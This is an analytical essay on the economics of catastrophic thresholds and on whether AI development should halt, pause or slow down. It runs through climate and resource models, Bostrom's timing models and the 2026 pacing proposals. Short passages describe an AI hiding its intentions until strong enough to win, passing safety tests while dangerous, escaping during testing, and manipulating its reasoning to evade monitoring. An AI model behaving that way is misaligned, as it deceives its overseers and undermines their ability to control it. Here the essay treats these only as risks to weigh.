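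Following this rule can mean stopping at once, although its defenders often contrast it with stopping early. In the game, the first step is worth taking only if its hazard rate is below 1/(L + 1). If the penalty is a million times the value of a level, the hazard rate must be below about one in a million. By the same rule, the bystander to Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder should accept a hazard rate of at most about 1 in 8,000. People who want to halt AI and people who want to continue can both use the rule to find out whether they disagree about the hazard rate, the damage or the gain.

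### Neither up nor down

Suppose the climber in the game, with L at 4 and the threshold somewhere from 1 to 10, ignores the advice to stop at 3 and reaches level 7 unharmed. If the catastrophe always comes immediately, she should stay there, even though she should not have climbed past 3. She now knows that the first seven levels are safe, so going down would lose her points without removing any danger. Going up is not worth the risk, because the next step has a hazard rate of one in three and the most she should accept is one in twelve.

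Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, proved a general version of this. A manager pumps water from an aquifer that slowly refills. If the stock falls below some level, salt water may get in and make the aquifer permanently useless. If the manager knows that level, there is a single best stock to aim for from any starting point, but if the level is unknown, there is an interval of stocks at which the best policy is to pump out as much as flows in.

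The interval exists because raising the water level and lowering it are worthwhile under different conditions. Letting the water rise doesn't reduce the risk, since the aquifer has already survived at the present level. It is worthwhile only if the water is worth more in the ground, for instance because a fuller aquifer is cheaper to pump. Drawing the water below its record low provides more to sell, but that gain has to cover the expected loss from ruining the aquifer. Within the interval, neither is worthwhile, and the larger the expected loss, the wider the interval. In Tsur and Zemel's worked example, it takes up more than 40% of the range in which a manager who faced no such risk would keep lowering the water.

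In *Accounting for global warming risks*, Tsur and Zemel (1996) found the same interval for greenhouse gases. A society inside the interval should emit only as much as nature removes. A society that starts outside it should move to the nearest end and stay there. Two societies with the same beliefs and values can therefore be right to stop at different levels, because one had already reached a higher level when it began to think about the problem.

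Applied to AI, this would mean that someone can call for a halt without asking anyone to give up existing systems. It would also mean that a developer who took a reckless step without causing harm is not thereby justified in taking the next one. Both conclusions assume that levels already reached are safe. Tsur and Zemel contrast their aquifer model with an earlier model of pollution, in which disaster can strike whether pollution is rising, falling or constant. With a state hazard like that, returning to a lower level may be worthwhile.

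### Holding at the edge

*Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) adds a hidden threshold to DICE, a model of the economy and the climate that many economists use to calculate what a carbon tax should be. The model's policymaker believes the threshold is equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest so far and 4.27°C of warming. Each safe rise therefore makes the next one more dangerous, as in the first version of the game. By the paper's formula, another tenth of a degree has about a 3% chance of crossing the threshold when warming is at 1°C, and about an 8% chance at 3°C.

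Crossing the threshold either makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide or reduces how much of it forests and oceans absorb. Without a threshold, the best policy in the model is a carbon tax of about $10 a ton in 2015, and warming peaks at 3.3°C. With the most severe thresholds that Lemoine and Traeger consider, the tax rises to about $14, and the peak falls to as low as 2.8°C. The published version, *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger 2014), also reports a peak up to half a degree lower, and finds that the threshold raises the tax by more as time goes on.

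This policy is surprisingly bold, since a path that climbs to 2.8°C is more likely than not to cross a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere up to 4.27°C. The policymaker accepts those odds because crossing the threshold makes the world poorer and hotter but doesn't end it, and people can then cut emissions harder. The model therefore doesn't justify taking the same gamble with a catastrophe that would leave no one to respond.

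The shape of the policy carries over better. At the highest temperature that has proved safe, the next bit of warming is expected to do much more harm than the last bit did, because only the next bit could reach the threshold. In a version of the model where temperature responds immediately to emissions, the best policy is to let the temperature rise to some level and then hold it there for most of a century.

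This doesn't work in the full model, because temperature lags behind emissions. It keeps rising for some time after emissions fall, and peaks only once the concentration of carbon dioxide is already declining. A policymaker who waits until the threshold to cut emissions will therefore cross it. Aguirre makes much the same point about the momentum behind AI. If people keep finding ways to get more out of existing systems after developers stop building larger ones, then capability also lags, and developers would have to stop before the level at which they want to end up.

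### Pending catastrophes

In any of these models, a climber who survives a step knows that the step was safe. Icarus could not know this, because wax takes time to melt. Liski and Salanié allow for a delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe. They compare the climber to a skater on ice that cracks some time before it breaks, although in their model nobody notices the crack. For example, past warming may already have doomed the Greenland ice sheet, and nobody can tell yet.

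The climber therefore has to estimate the probability that a catastrophe is pending, which Liski and Salanié call the "legacy of the past". Suppose that a step has a 10% chance of triggering a catastrophe, which then has a constant chance of striking per unit of time and takes five years on average to strike. The probability of a pending catastrophe is 10% just after the step. It falls to about 4% after five years without a catastrophe and about 1.5% after ten, because survival gradually provides evidence that the step was safe.

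The speed of the climb also matters. If a climber takes five steps at once, each with a 2% chance of triggering a delayed catastrophe, the chance that one is pending is about 10%. If she had spaced the same steps five years apart, it would be only about 3.4% just after the last step, because the earlier steps would have had time to show their effects. Both climbers reach the same height with the same clean record, but the slow one has much better evidence that she is safe. AI developers who release a more capable system every few months are in the fast climber's position, unless any catastrophe would follow within weeks of the step that triggered it.

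Liski and Salanié's answer to what the climber should do about a catastrophe that may be pending depends on two stopping levels. The first, QE, is where she would stop if she were certain that nothing was pending. At that level, the gain equals the hazard rate times the damage, discounted because the damage would arrive late. The second, QD, is the level she would aim for if she were certain that a catastrophe was on its way. The hazard rate no longer matters in that case, because the catastrophe is coming anyway. She should climb as long as one more unit of height brings more gain than it adds to the damage the catastrophe will do.

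When QE is the lower of the two and she doesn't know whether anything is pending, the condition for stopping combines both considerations:

marginal gain = d × [(1 − π) × hazard rate × damage + π × extra damage per unit of height].

Here π is the chance that a catastrophe is pending, and d is a discount for the delay. With an average delay of five years and a discount rate of 5% a year, d is 0.8. If π is 0, she stops at QE, and as π rises, her stopping point moves up toward QD.

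A planner of this kind is a fatalist. The more likely it is that a past step has already triggered the catastrophe, the further she climbs, because holding back would do little to reduce the damage and she may as well take the benefits of climbing. Liski and Salanié simulate a pandemic in which too many infections may cause the health system to collapse. A government that gives heavy weight to the economy would stop at an infection level of 50 if it knew that no collapse was pending, and at 110 if it knew that one was. In their example of a carbon budget, the planner never stops emitting if π is above a critical value, which makes the catastrophe certain.

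If QD is the lower level, the planner becomes cautious instead. This happens when being at a lower level at the time of the catastrophe would make it much less bad, as it would for a skater who has turned back toward the shore. The planner then retreats in case a catastrophe is pending, and retreats further and for longer if that is more likely. In the simulation, a government that cares mainly about preventing deaths starts from an infection level of 230 and orders a complete lockdown.

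The government also lifts the lockdown. While infections are below their previous peak, it takes no new risks, and each month without a collapse makes it less likely that one is pending. Eventually it lets infections return to 230 and stops there, because going higher would carry a new risk. Nobody's values changed between the lockdown and the reopening, and neither decision was a mistake.

So a halt can rationally end even if researchers discover nothing in the meantime. This partly answers a difficulty for the option-value argument, which works only if information arrives during the wait. When catastrophes come with a delay, waiting provides some information, but only about steps people have already taken. A decade without catastrophe can show that today's AI systems are probably safe to live with, but not whether the next ones are.

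The length of such a halt depends on the delay. To lower the chance of a pending catastrophe from 10% to 1%, the climber would have to wait about 12 years if the average delay is five years, but only about 14 months if it is six months. Nobody has a good estimate of this delay for AI.

Delay has another effect, which favors climbing. Liski and Salanié (2019) describe the planner as living on "borrowed time" in an earlier draft, *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*. She gets the benefit of each step now, while any catastrophe it triggers comes later, so a planner who discounts the future will climb higher than she would if the catastrophe came at once. This is correct within the model, but it is an uncomfortable reason for boldness when other people will suffer the catastrophe.

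Liski and Salanié use the model to explain why similar Nordic countries responded so differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that nobody could contain the virus and that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. Finland and Norway closed down early. By the end of 2022, total excess deaths in these countries were comparable. On this reading, the governments had similar values but different beliefs about whether the disaster was already on its way. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't test the model, because the countries could have differed in other ways and the governments never published a value of π.

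For someone worried about AI, the model recommends fatalism if the catastrophe is extinction and retreating to less advanced AI would not make it any less complete. A person who was sure that doom was already on its way would have no reason to give up the benefits of AI in the meantime. But Liski and Salanié assume that nobody can stop a catastrophe once a step has triggered it, which may be false for AI. If a dangerous system is already running but hasn't yet acted, people might find it and shut it down. Retreat might then prevent the disaster, which is a much better reason for caution than making it less severe.

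### Good news that favors caution

Liski and Salanié's cautious planner relaxes after surviving for a while. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) describes a decision-maker who does the opposite. She too can cross the threshold without noticing. After that, a catastrophe may strike at any time, at a constant rate, and nothing she does can reduce the danger. Each step adds permanently to her height, so she can choose only how fast to climb.

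In their main example, there is a 90% chance that the threshold is at the very bottom, so that she has already crossed it, and a 10% chance that it is at a height of 10. If she has crossed it, the catastrophe will come after one year on average. Someone who ignored the effect of climbing on future risk would climb at 2 units a year. She starts at 1.85, nearly as fast, because she probably has little left to protect. If she knew the threshold was at 10, she would start at only 0.59.

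After she has gone five years without a catastrophe, the chance that she crossed the threshold at the start has fallen from 90% to about 6%. By then she has slowed down so much that she is climbing more slowly than the person who knew all along. She slows down because the threshold is probably still ahead, so she now has something worth protecting. Guillouet and Martimort call this the pseudo-learning effect.

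A clean record gives Guillouet and Martimort's climber no reason to speed up. It shows only that she hasn't crossed the threshold, and their example assumes from the start that one exists. Her record would support speeding up only if she had also doubted whether there was a threshold at all. People often reason differently about AI, arguing that because nothing terrible has happened, the fears were exaggerated and we can speed up.

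This does not contradict Liski and Salanié either. Their fatalist would also become more careful if she learned that no disaster was pending. Their cautious planner relaxes because she had been holding back to reduce the damage from a disaster that now seems unlikely. A climber who can't reduce the damage has no such reason to hold back.

The main weakness of Guillouet and Martimort's model as a guide to AI is that a decision-maker who stops gets a payoff of zero, the same as one who has suffered the catastrophe. This helps explain why she never stops for good, and in the example she reaches a height of 10 after about 18 years. Guillouet and Martimort note that she would be more reluctant to risk a catastrophe if it did further harm. For a society that already has a great deal to lose, the model is better evidence about when to slow down than about whether to stop.

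### Where AI may not fit

The right amount of caution in such models depends on details, and AI differs from an aquifer in many of them. *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2021) classifies the models by what triggers the event, what the world is like afterward and what form the damage takes, and people who study AI disagree about all three.

In most of these models, the climber moves exactly as far as she chooses. Décamps and his colleagues drop this assumption by adding random shocks, such as a drought that lowers a reservoir without anyone drawing water from it. In some cases, the manager should let the reserves build up above their record low before taking anything out, to leave room for bad luck. In other cases, there is no best policy, because moving slightly faster towards the threshold is always better, but a single leap might carry her far past it. AI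 developers may also go further than they intended. In the climbing game with ten possible thresholds, the step from level 2 to level 3 has a hazard rate of 12.5%. If the climber might land on level 4 by accident, the hazard rate rises to as much as 25%.

The models also treat the threshold as fixed. If the threshold for AI is the loss of human control, research can raise it and may also show where it is. Guillouet and Martimort mention outside signals, such as scientific progress, only as a possible extension. Leaving out what could be learned while waiting may understate the value of a pause. However, the models also usually leave out dangers that advanced AI might remove, such as pandemics, so they may undervalue climbing too. Economists who model AI directly include some of these considerations.

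Liski and Salanié assume that a pending catastrophe is equally likely to strike at any moment, so a quiet year is reassuring. But a hostile AI might wait until it was strong enough to win. Its good behavior until then would be no evidence of safety, because a safe AI would behave well too. This makes the assumption too optimistic here, especially in the scenario that worries MIRI most.

The model also has only one climber. Liski and Salanié report that in a version with two countries, one country's commitment to stop emitting can lead the other to stop too, sometimes with the best result for both. But rivals in AI may not share the same risk or agree about how large it is, and whoever decides whether to take the next step may not bear most of the loss.

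The most important assumption is that the climber knows how likely the threshold is to be at each level, even though she doesn't know where it is. In the climbing game with L at 4, she should stop at level 3 if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10, at 8 if the range is 1 to 20, and at 48 if it is 1 to 100. If the range is 1 to 5, she has nothing to gain by starting. Careful calculation can't make up for a bad guess about the range, and nobody has a good way to choose the range for AI.

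Climate economists have the same problem in a milder form. Lemoine and Traeger call their probabilities "guesstimates", but they find that even a policymaker with an extreme dislike of uncertain probabilities would raise the 2015 carbon tax by only 6%. Lowering the highest possible threshold from 4.27°C to 3°C had a larger effect, raising the tax under the most severe thresholds from about $14 to as much as $16.50. In theory, disliking such uncertainty can even make a policymaker less careful, because she may prefer to save her money for a disaster that she doubts she can prevent. But the later simulations in *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) again favored a higher tax.

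The one-step rule is more robust than calculating a stopping level, because part of it needs no probabilities. The climber can work out the highest hazard rate she should accept from what she has, what she would gain and what she would lose. She then only needs to know whether the risk of the next step is below that limit, not how dangerous later steps are, at least if the danger doesn't fall higher up. This is still difficult with AI. If the limit is anywhere near 1 in 8,000, someone has to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 10,000 in a system that nobody has built before.

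## The case for going on because waiting is also dangerous

A climber who stops in the climbing game keeps her points, but in real life people continue to age and die while they wait. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and an AI that could cure most of them would save more lives than any medicine in history. Waiting is therefore a state hazard too. Losey made a similar claim without numbers, and Bostrom (2026) does the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

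### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. Bostrom prefers to compare it to bypass surgery. Without the operation, a patient with severe heart disease might live several more months, but his small daily risk of dying adds up. The operation could kill him at once, but if it succeeds, he gains many years of better health.

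Bostrom asks only what would be best for people alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of those 20-year-olds die each year, so someone who stayed that healthy would live another 1,400 years on average.

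If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The acceptable risk is so high because the prize is 35 times as large as the stake. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if it also made each year twice as good.

The arithmetic is correct, but it treats extinction only as a large number of deaths. Bostrom says in a footnote that x could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance of extinction then counts the same as certain death for 97% of people, with very long lives for the rest. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, because it also ends humanity's future, should reject the 97% figure even if they accept every other number.

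### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's next model lets safety research lower the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch, m₁ the death rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which the risk is falling. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should launch when it falls to 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and they would have had an 81% chance of surviving the launch, so waiting would also lower the average chance of survival by about 2 points.

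If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it falls by 50% a year, the best wait is 3.9 years, because the risk is soon small. If it falls by 1% a year, launching immediately is best, because people would gain too little by waiting.

Bostrom then changes what a year of life is worth. He discounts future years by 3% a year, assumes life after superintelligence is twice as good, and finally gives extra years diminishing value, so the thousandth year adds less than the fiftieth. The table adds these changes one at a time. The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the middle column follows from his formulas.

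| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Also, life after the launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Also, extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 8.4 years |

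Discounting alone reduces the 97% figure by more than half, because a life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth only about 33 years today. The waiting times change much less. They depend mainly on how fast safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured.

Bostrom also makes only a mild allowance for diminishing value. On his middle setting, a person would accept a 40% chance of dying immediately in exchange for doubling the value of the years ahead. He bases the setting on studies in health economics, but I doubt many people would take that bet.

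The model's death rate is a bigger problem. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population each year, lower than the model's 2.5%, because most people alive are fairly young. Their death rate would rise as they aged, but fewer people would die in the first decade or two of waiting than the model assumes. If the rate stayed at 0.8%, the best wait in the example would be about 19 years instead of 9.4. For people now alive, the best wait is somewhere between the two.

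### Future people and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to count only existing people. Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many readers to care about the enormous number of people who could live in the far future. Häggström accuses him of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that we should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying would follow from a particular moral view.

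Bostrom replied to similar criticism when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. He said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but his conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating the condition, and a politician could easily miss that condition.

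Suppose we care only about whether humanity gets safely through the launch, no matter who is alive to see it. The only reason not to wait is then the risk of some other catastrophe, which I will again put at 0.2% a year. If research cuts the risk of the launch by 10% a year, we should wait until that risk is below 2%. Starting from a risk of 20%, that takes about 22 years, compared with eight months under the person-affecting model. Starting from 50%, it takes about 31 years. People who agree on all the facts can still differ by decades on how long to wait, because they have different values.

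Other critics say that Bostrom misdescribes what living people want. In the LessWrong discussion, Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves these wishes out. Bostrom answered that although concern for children favors waiting, concern for elderly parents favors hurrying. This answer covers living relatives but doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

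Researchers can study how strong that wish is. One participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Another replied that almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if the people already alive stayed happy until they died. Better surveys could show what people want, but not whether their wishes about the future should count.

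The same discussion raised the objection that, by this reasoning, earlier generations should also have gambled humanity's survival on a chance of immortality. Bostrom could answer that no earlier generation had a realistic chance of it. Still, if ten generations in a row had each accepted a 20% risk of extinction, humanity would have had about an 11% chance of surviving.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient risks his own life, while a launch would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused. Bostrom replied on LessWrong that one can study the tradeoffs without settling who should decide.

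Who decides when to launch matters, because people's interests conflict. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. By his formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with five years left should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favors hurrying, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A young person could accept all his numbers and still object to risking her life for someone else's cure.

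### Cures without superintelligence

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false choice. Medical research can continue without superintelligence, and narrow AI systems can speed it up. People who are dying could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares think these methods offer the sick a better chance than a superintelligence that would probably kill them along with everyone else.

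This is mostly a dispute about facts. By Bostrom's formula, if ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best wait in the example would rise from 9.4 years to about 15. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would make waiting less dangerous, and says that if we were confident of a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. But he doubts that weaker AI systems will reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

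Brain preservation would have the same effect if it worked, since people who died during the wait could still benefit from a later launch. But nobody has revived a preserved brain, and hardly anyone signs up for the procedure. It would be odd to dismiss superintelligent medicine as speculative and then rely on brain preservation.

Yudkowsky and Soares also put the risk much higher than most people do. Suppose it is 95% and research lowers it by only 1% a year. By Bostrom's formulas, the best wait is about 31 years if future years count equally, and 93 years if they are discounted by 3% a year. If research makes no progress, the same discounting changes the answer from launching now to never launching. So someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's beliefs about the risk can use Bostrom's method to argue for a very long halt.

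### Hurry to the capability, then stop

Bostrom thinks a year of safety research is much more useful once researchers have the actual system to study, rather than equally useful whenever it happens, as assumed so far. They can run the system under restrictions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. He expects safety to improve very quickly for a few months and fairly quickly for another year, then more slowly as the easier problems run out.

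In one of his scenarios, AGI is ten years away, and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then by 25% over the next year, and slowly after that. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the risk would be about 30% when AGI arrived, and the best plan would be to wait another 1.3 years and launch when the risk was about 16%. If the risk today were 20%, the best plan would be to launch 3.6 months after AGI arrived, when the risk was about 8%.

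Bostrom also considers what people should do if they can make AGI arrive sooner. In the version where the risk starts at 20%, they should build it immediately instead of in ten years, then wait 1.3 years. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk would be about 10% instead of 8%, but the benefits would arrive nine years earlier.

This is an argument for stopping, though much closer to the threshold than Aguirre would allow. Bostrom wants developers to climb quickly to the last safe level, learn what they can there, and then decide whether to take the final step. But the pause lengths he calculates are often exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because he assumes progress slows at those points. If the fast progress lasted longer, many of the pauses should last longer.

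The plan also assumes that a finished system is harmless until people launch it. Bostrom admits that there may be no single moment of launch, but his models place all the danger there. If an AI could escape during testing, or improve itself out of control inside the laboratory, building it would already be the fatal step, and a pause before launch would come too late. Where the threshold lies is a factual question, and I think it matters more to his advice than any of his assumptions about life expectancy.

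A further model adds safety tests. It assumes that the risk when AGI arrives is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. As research makes the system safer, developers test it repeatedly, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. They should launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, because developers can stop waiting once they have good evidence.

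This is the option-value argument again, except that the information comes from a system people have already built. It also requires accurate test results. A dangerous AI that behaved well during tests would pass more often than in Bostrom's model, so developers would launch it sooner.

### What extra wealth and longer lives are worth

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept for the sake of economic growth. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. People choose how long to run it. They should continue as long as

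growth rate ≥ yearly risk × value of a year of life,

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. This has the same form as Liski and Salanié's stopping rule. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the value today is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, people should stop when it reaches 10.

How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility and write as γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the value of a year of life rises slowly. People should then run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken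 a 4% risk. These figures assume a yearly risk of 1%. If the yearly risk is 2%, people should never start in either case.

In Jones's second model, people take a single risk when they adopt the AI. Besides faster growth, he considers a "singularity" that makes everyone infinitely rich, and a version in which AI also halves the death rate, so people live to 200 on average instead of 100. The table gives the highest risk people should accept.

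| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth adds little to the value of a year of life. On Jones's scale, a year is worth 6 at today's consumption and can never be worth more than 7. Risking 6 to gain 1 is acceptable only if the chance of losing is below one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain anyway, once future years are discounted, which lowers the acceptable risk to about 7%. Longer life avoids this limit because a second century adds more years to enjoy.

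So the case for accepting a large risk depends mainly on cures, not on wealth. Whether AI would bring those cures is a factual question, while γ describes people's preferences. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports Jones's concern that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. He also says that extra income is worth more to poor people, so poorer countries may be more willing than rich ones to take the risk.

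One of his results seems to contradict Bostrom's critics. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk, from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer.

I don't think this is a good reason to hurry. Jones compares adopting the AI now with never adopting it. If people could adopt it 50 years later at a much lower risk, nearly all of those future generations would still get the longer lives. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and that delaying until the risk is lower may be best. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends Jones's model to decisions about pausing. After its code was corrected in 2025, the results included cases in which some pause is optimal.

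### Whether a pause would add to the danger

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. This reason to go on doesn't depend on curing aging, and her claims are almost entirely empirical.

She mainly argues that a pause would damage safety research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so they build it, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause would interrupt this process by leaving researchers with only older models to test their ideas on. Before GPT-3 in 2020, she says, researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to study. In her view, their theoretical work achieved very little and may have spread misleading ideas.

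That history is some evidence against MIRI's hope for a theory developed during a long halt. But researchers in a pause would keep the systems they already have, and those are far more capable now than when Belrose was writing, when GPT-4 was the leading model. Her argument is therefore stronger against an early pause than a late one.

She is also more optimistic than MIRI about correcting AI systems. Developers can read and change every number inside an AI, which nobody can do with a human brain. She thinks training would almost certainly weaken a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan wouldn't improve the AI's score. But developers can read the numbers without understanding them. Training is also unlikely to remove a plan that doesn't affect the score, so her argument depends on whether hidden plans tend to affect behavior during training.

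Belrose's second claim is that capability would jump suddenly when a pause ended, because computer chips would have kept improving during it. Her third is that development would move underground or to countries with looser rules. Supporters of a pause can reply that they want an international agreement that also covers chips. She thinks governments are unlikely to agree on one, and that if they did, the power needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. The risk of tyranny, which would also be a catastrophe, is a serious objection to a permanent worldwide ban but a much weaker one to a short pause at a few companies.

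Bostrom warns that a pause could exempt the military, become permanent, or come so early that people refuse to pause again when it would be more useful. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors on extra safety work. This needs no new enforcement authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it can last only as long as the lead, which he puts at a few months at most, and in many of his own calculations the pause should last more than a year.

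## The case for moving more slowly instead of stopping

In 2026 many of the people who build AI proposed slowing development rather than pausing it, so that safety work could keep up with advances in capability.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also wrote that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown. People who disagreed about when to slow down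 could therefore all sign.

By September two of the signers wanted to slow down soon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no developer could keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He published this three days after his company released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He worries most that monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and it tries not to train on that reasoning so that a model has no incentive to hide anything in it. But newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards that they must meet before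 going further.

Six days later, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers now have a good use for extra time. He agrees with Belrose that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when people first proposed one. He compares studying the dangers of AI on that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can learn from them how such behavior arises. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

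In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He asks for a law that would make developers wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The wait would last about 60 to 90 days unless a regulator extended it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is testing a 14-day version. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior matches what its developers intend.

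The most detailed proposals come from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the government four options:

1. Halt improvements to frontier models for a while, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. Reserve computing power for other uses, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so that they gain little by disguising capability research as safety work.
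3. Allow only older models to help with AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Set a risk ceiling. Outside assessors with access to each company would estimate its danger, and the government would cap it at, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The forecasters would start with the simple halt, then move to either the second or the third option, and finally to the risk ceiling. They like the ceiling best because it limits the danger itself, and a company could meet it by choosing safer methods instead of slowing down. They admit that a ceiling of 1% a month is "enormously high". American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But the forecasters doubt that companies could do much better while AI is improving itself quickly.

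They are confident that aggressive pacing should begin around the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which they expect between 2027 and 2030. They disagree among themselves about whether it should begin now.

### What a speed limit has to measure

A speed limit works because cars have speedometers, but there is no equally reliable way to measure how fast AI is advancing. A cap on computing power alone, like Aguirre's, would let capability keep rising as algorithms improved.

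Pachocki has proposed a different measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests comparing models by how well they predict the next fragment of a text they have not seen. The score, log-perplexity, falls as prediction improves. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99 on the company's main test, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI's models became very good at mathematics and at breaking into computers when their scores fell below 0.8. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below certain scores until they can monitor AI better.

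A perplexity score would measure how far AI has advanced, but it wouldn't show where the danger is. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he has not proposed a first limit or a date. Microsoft's head of AI objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

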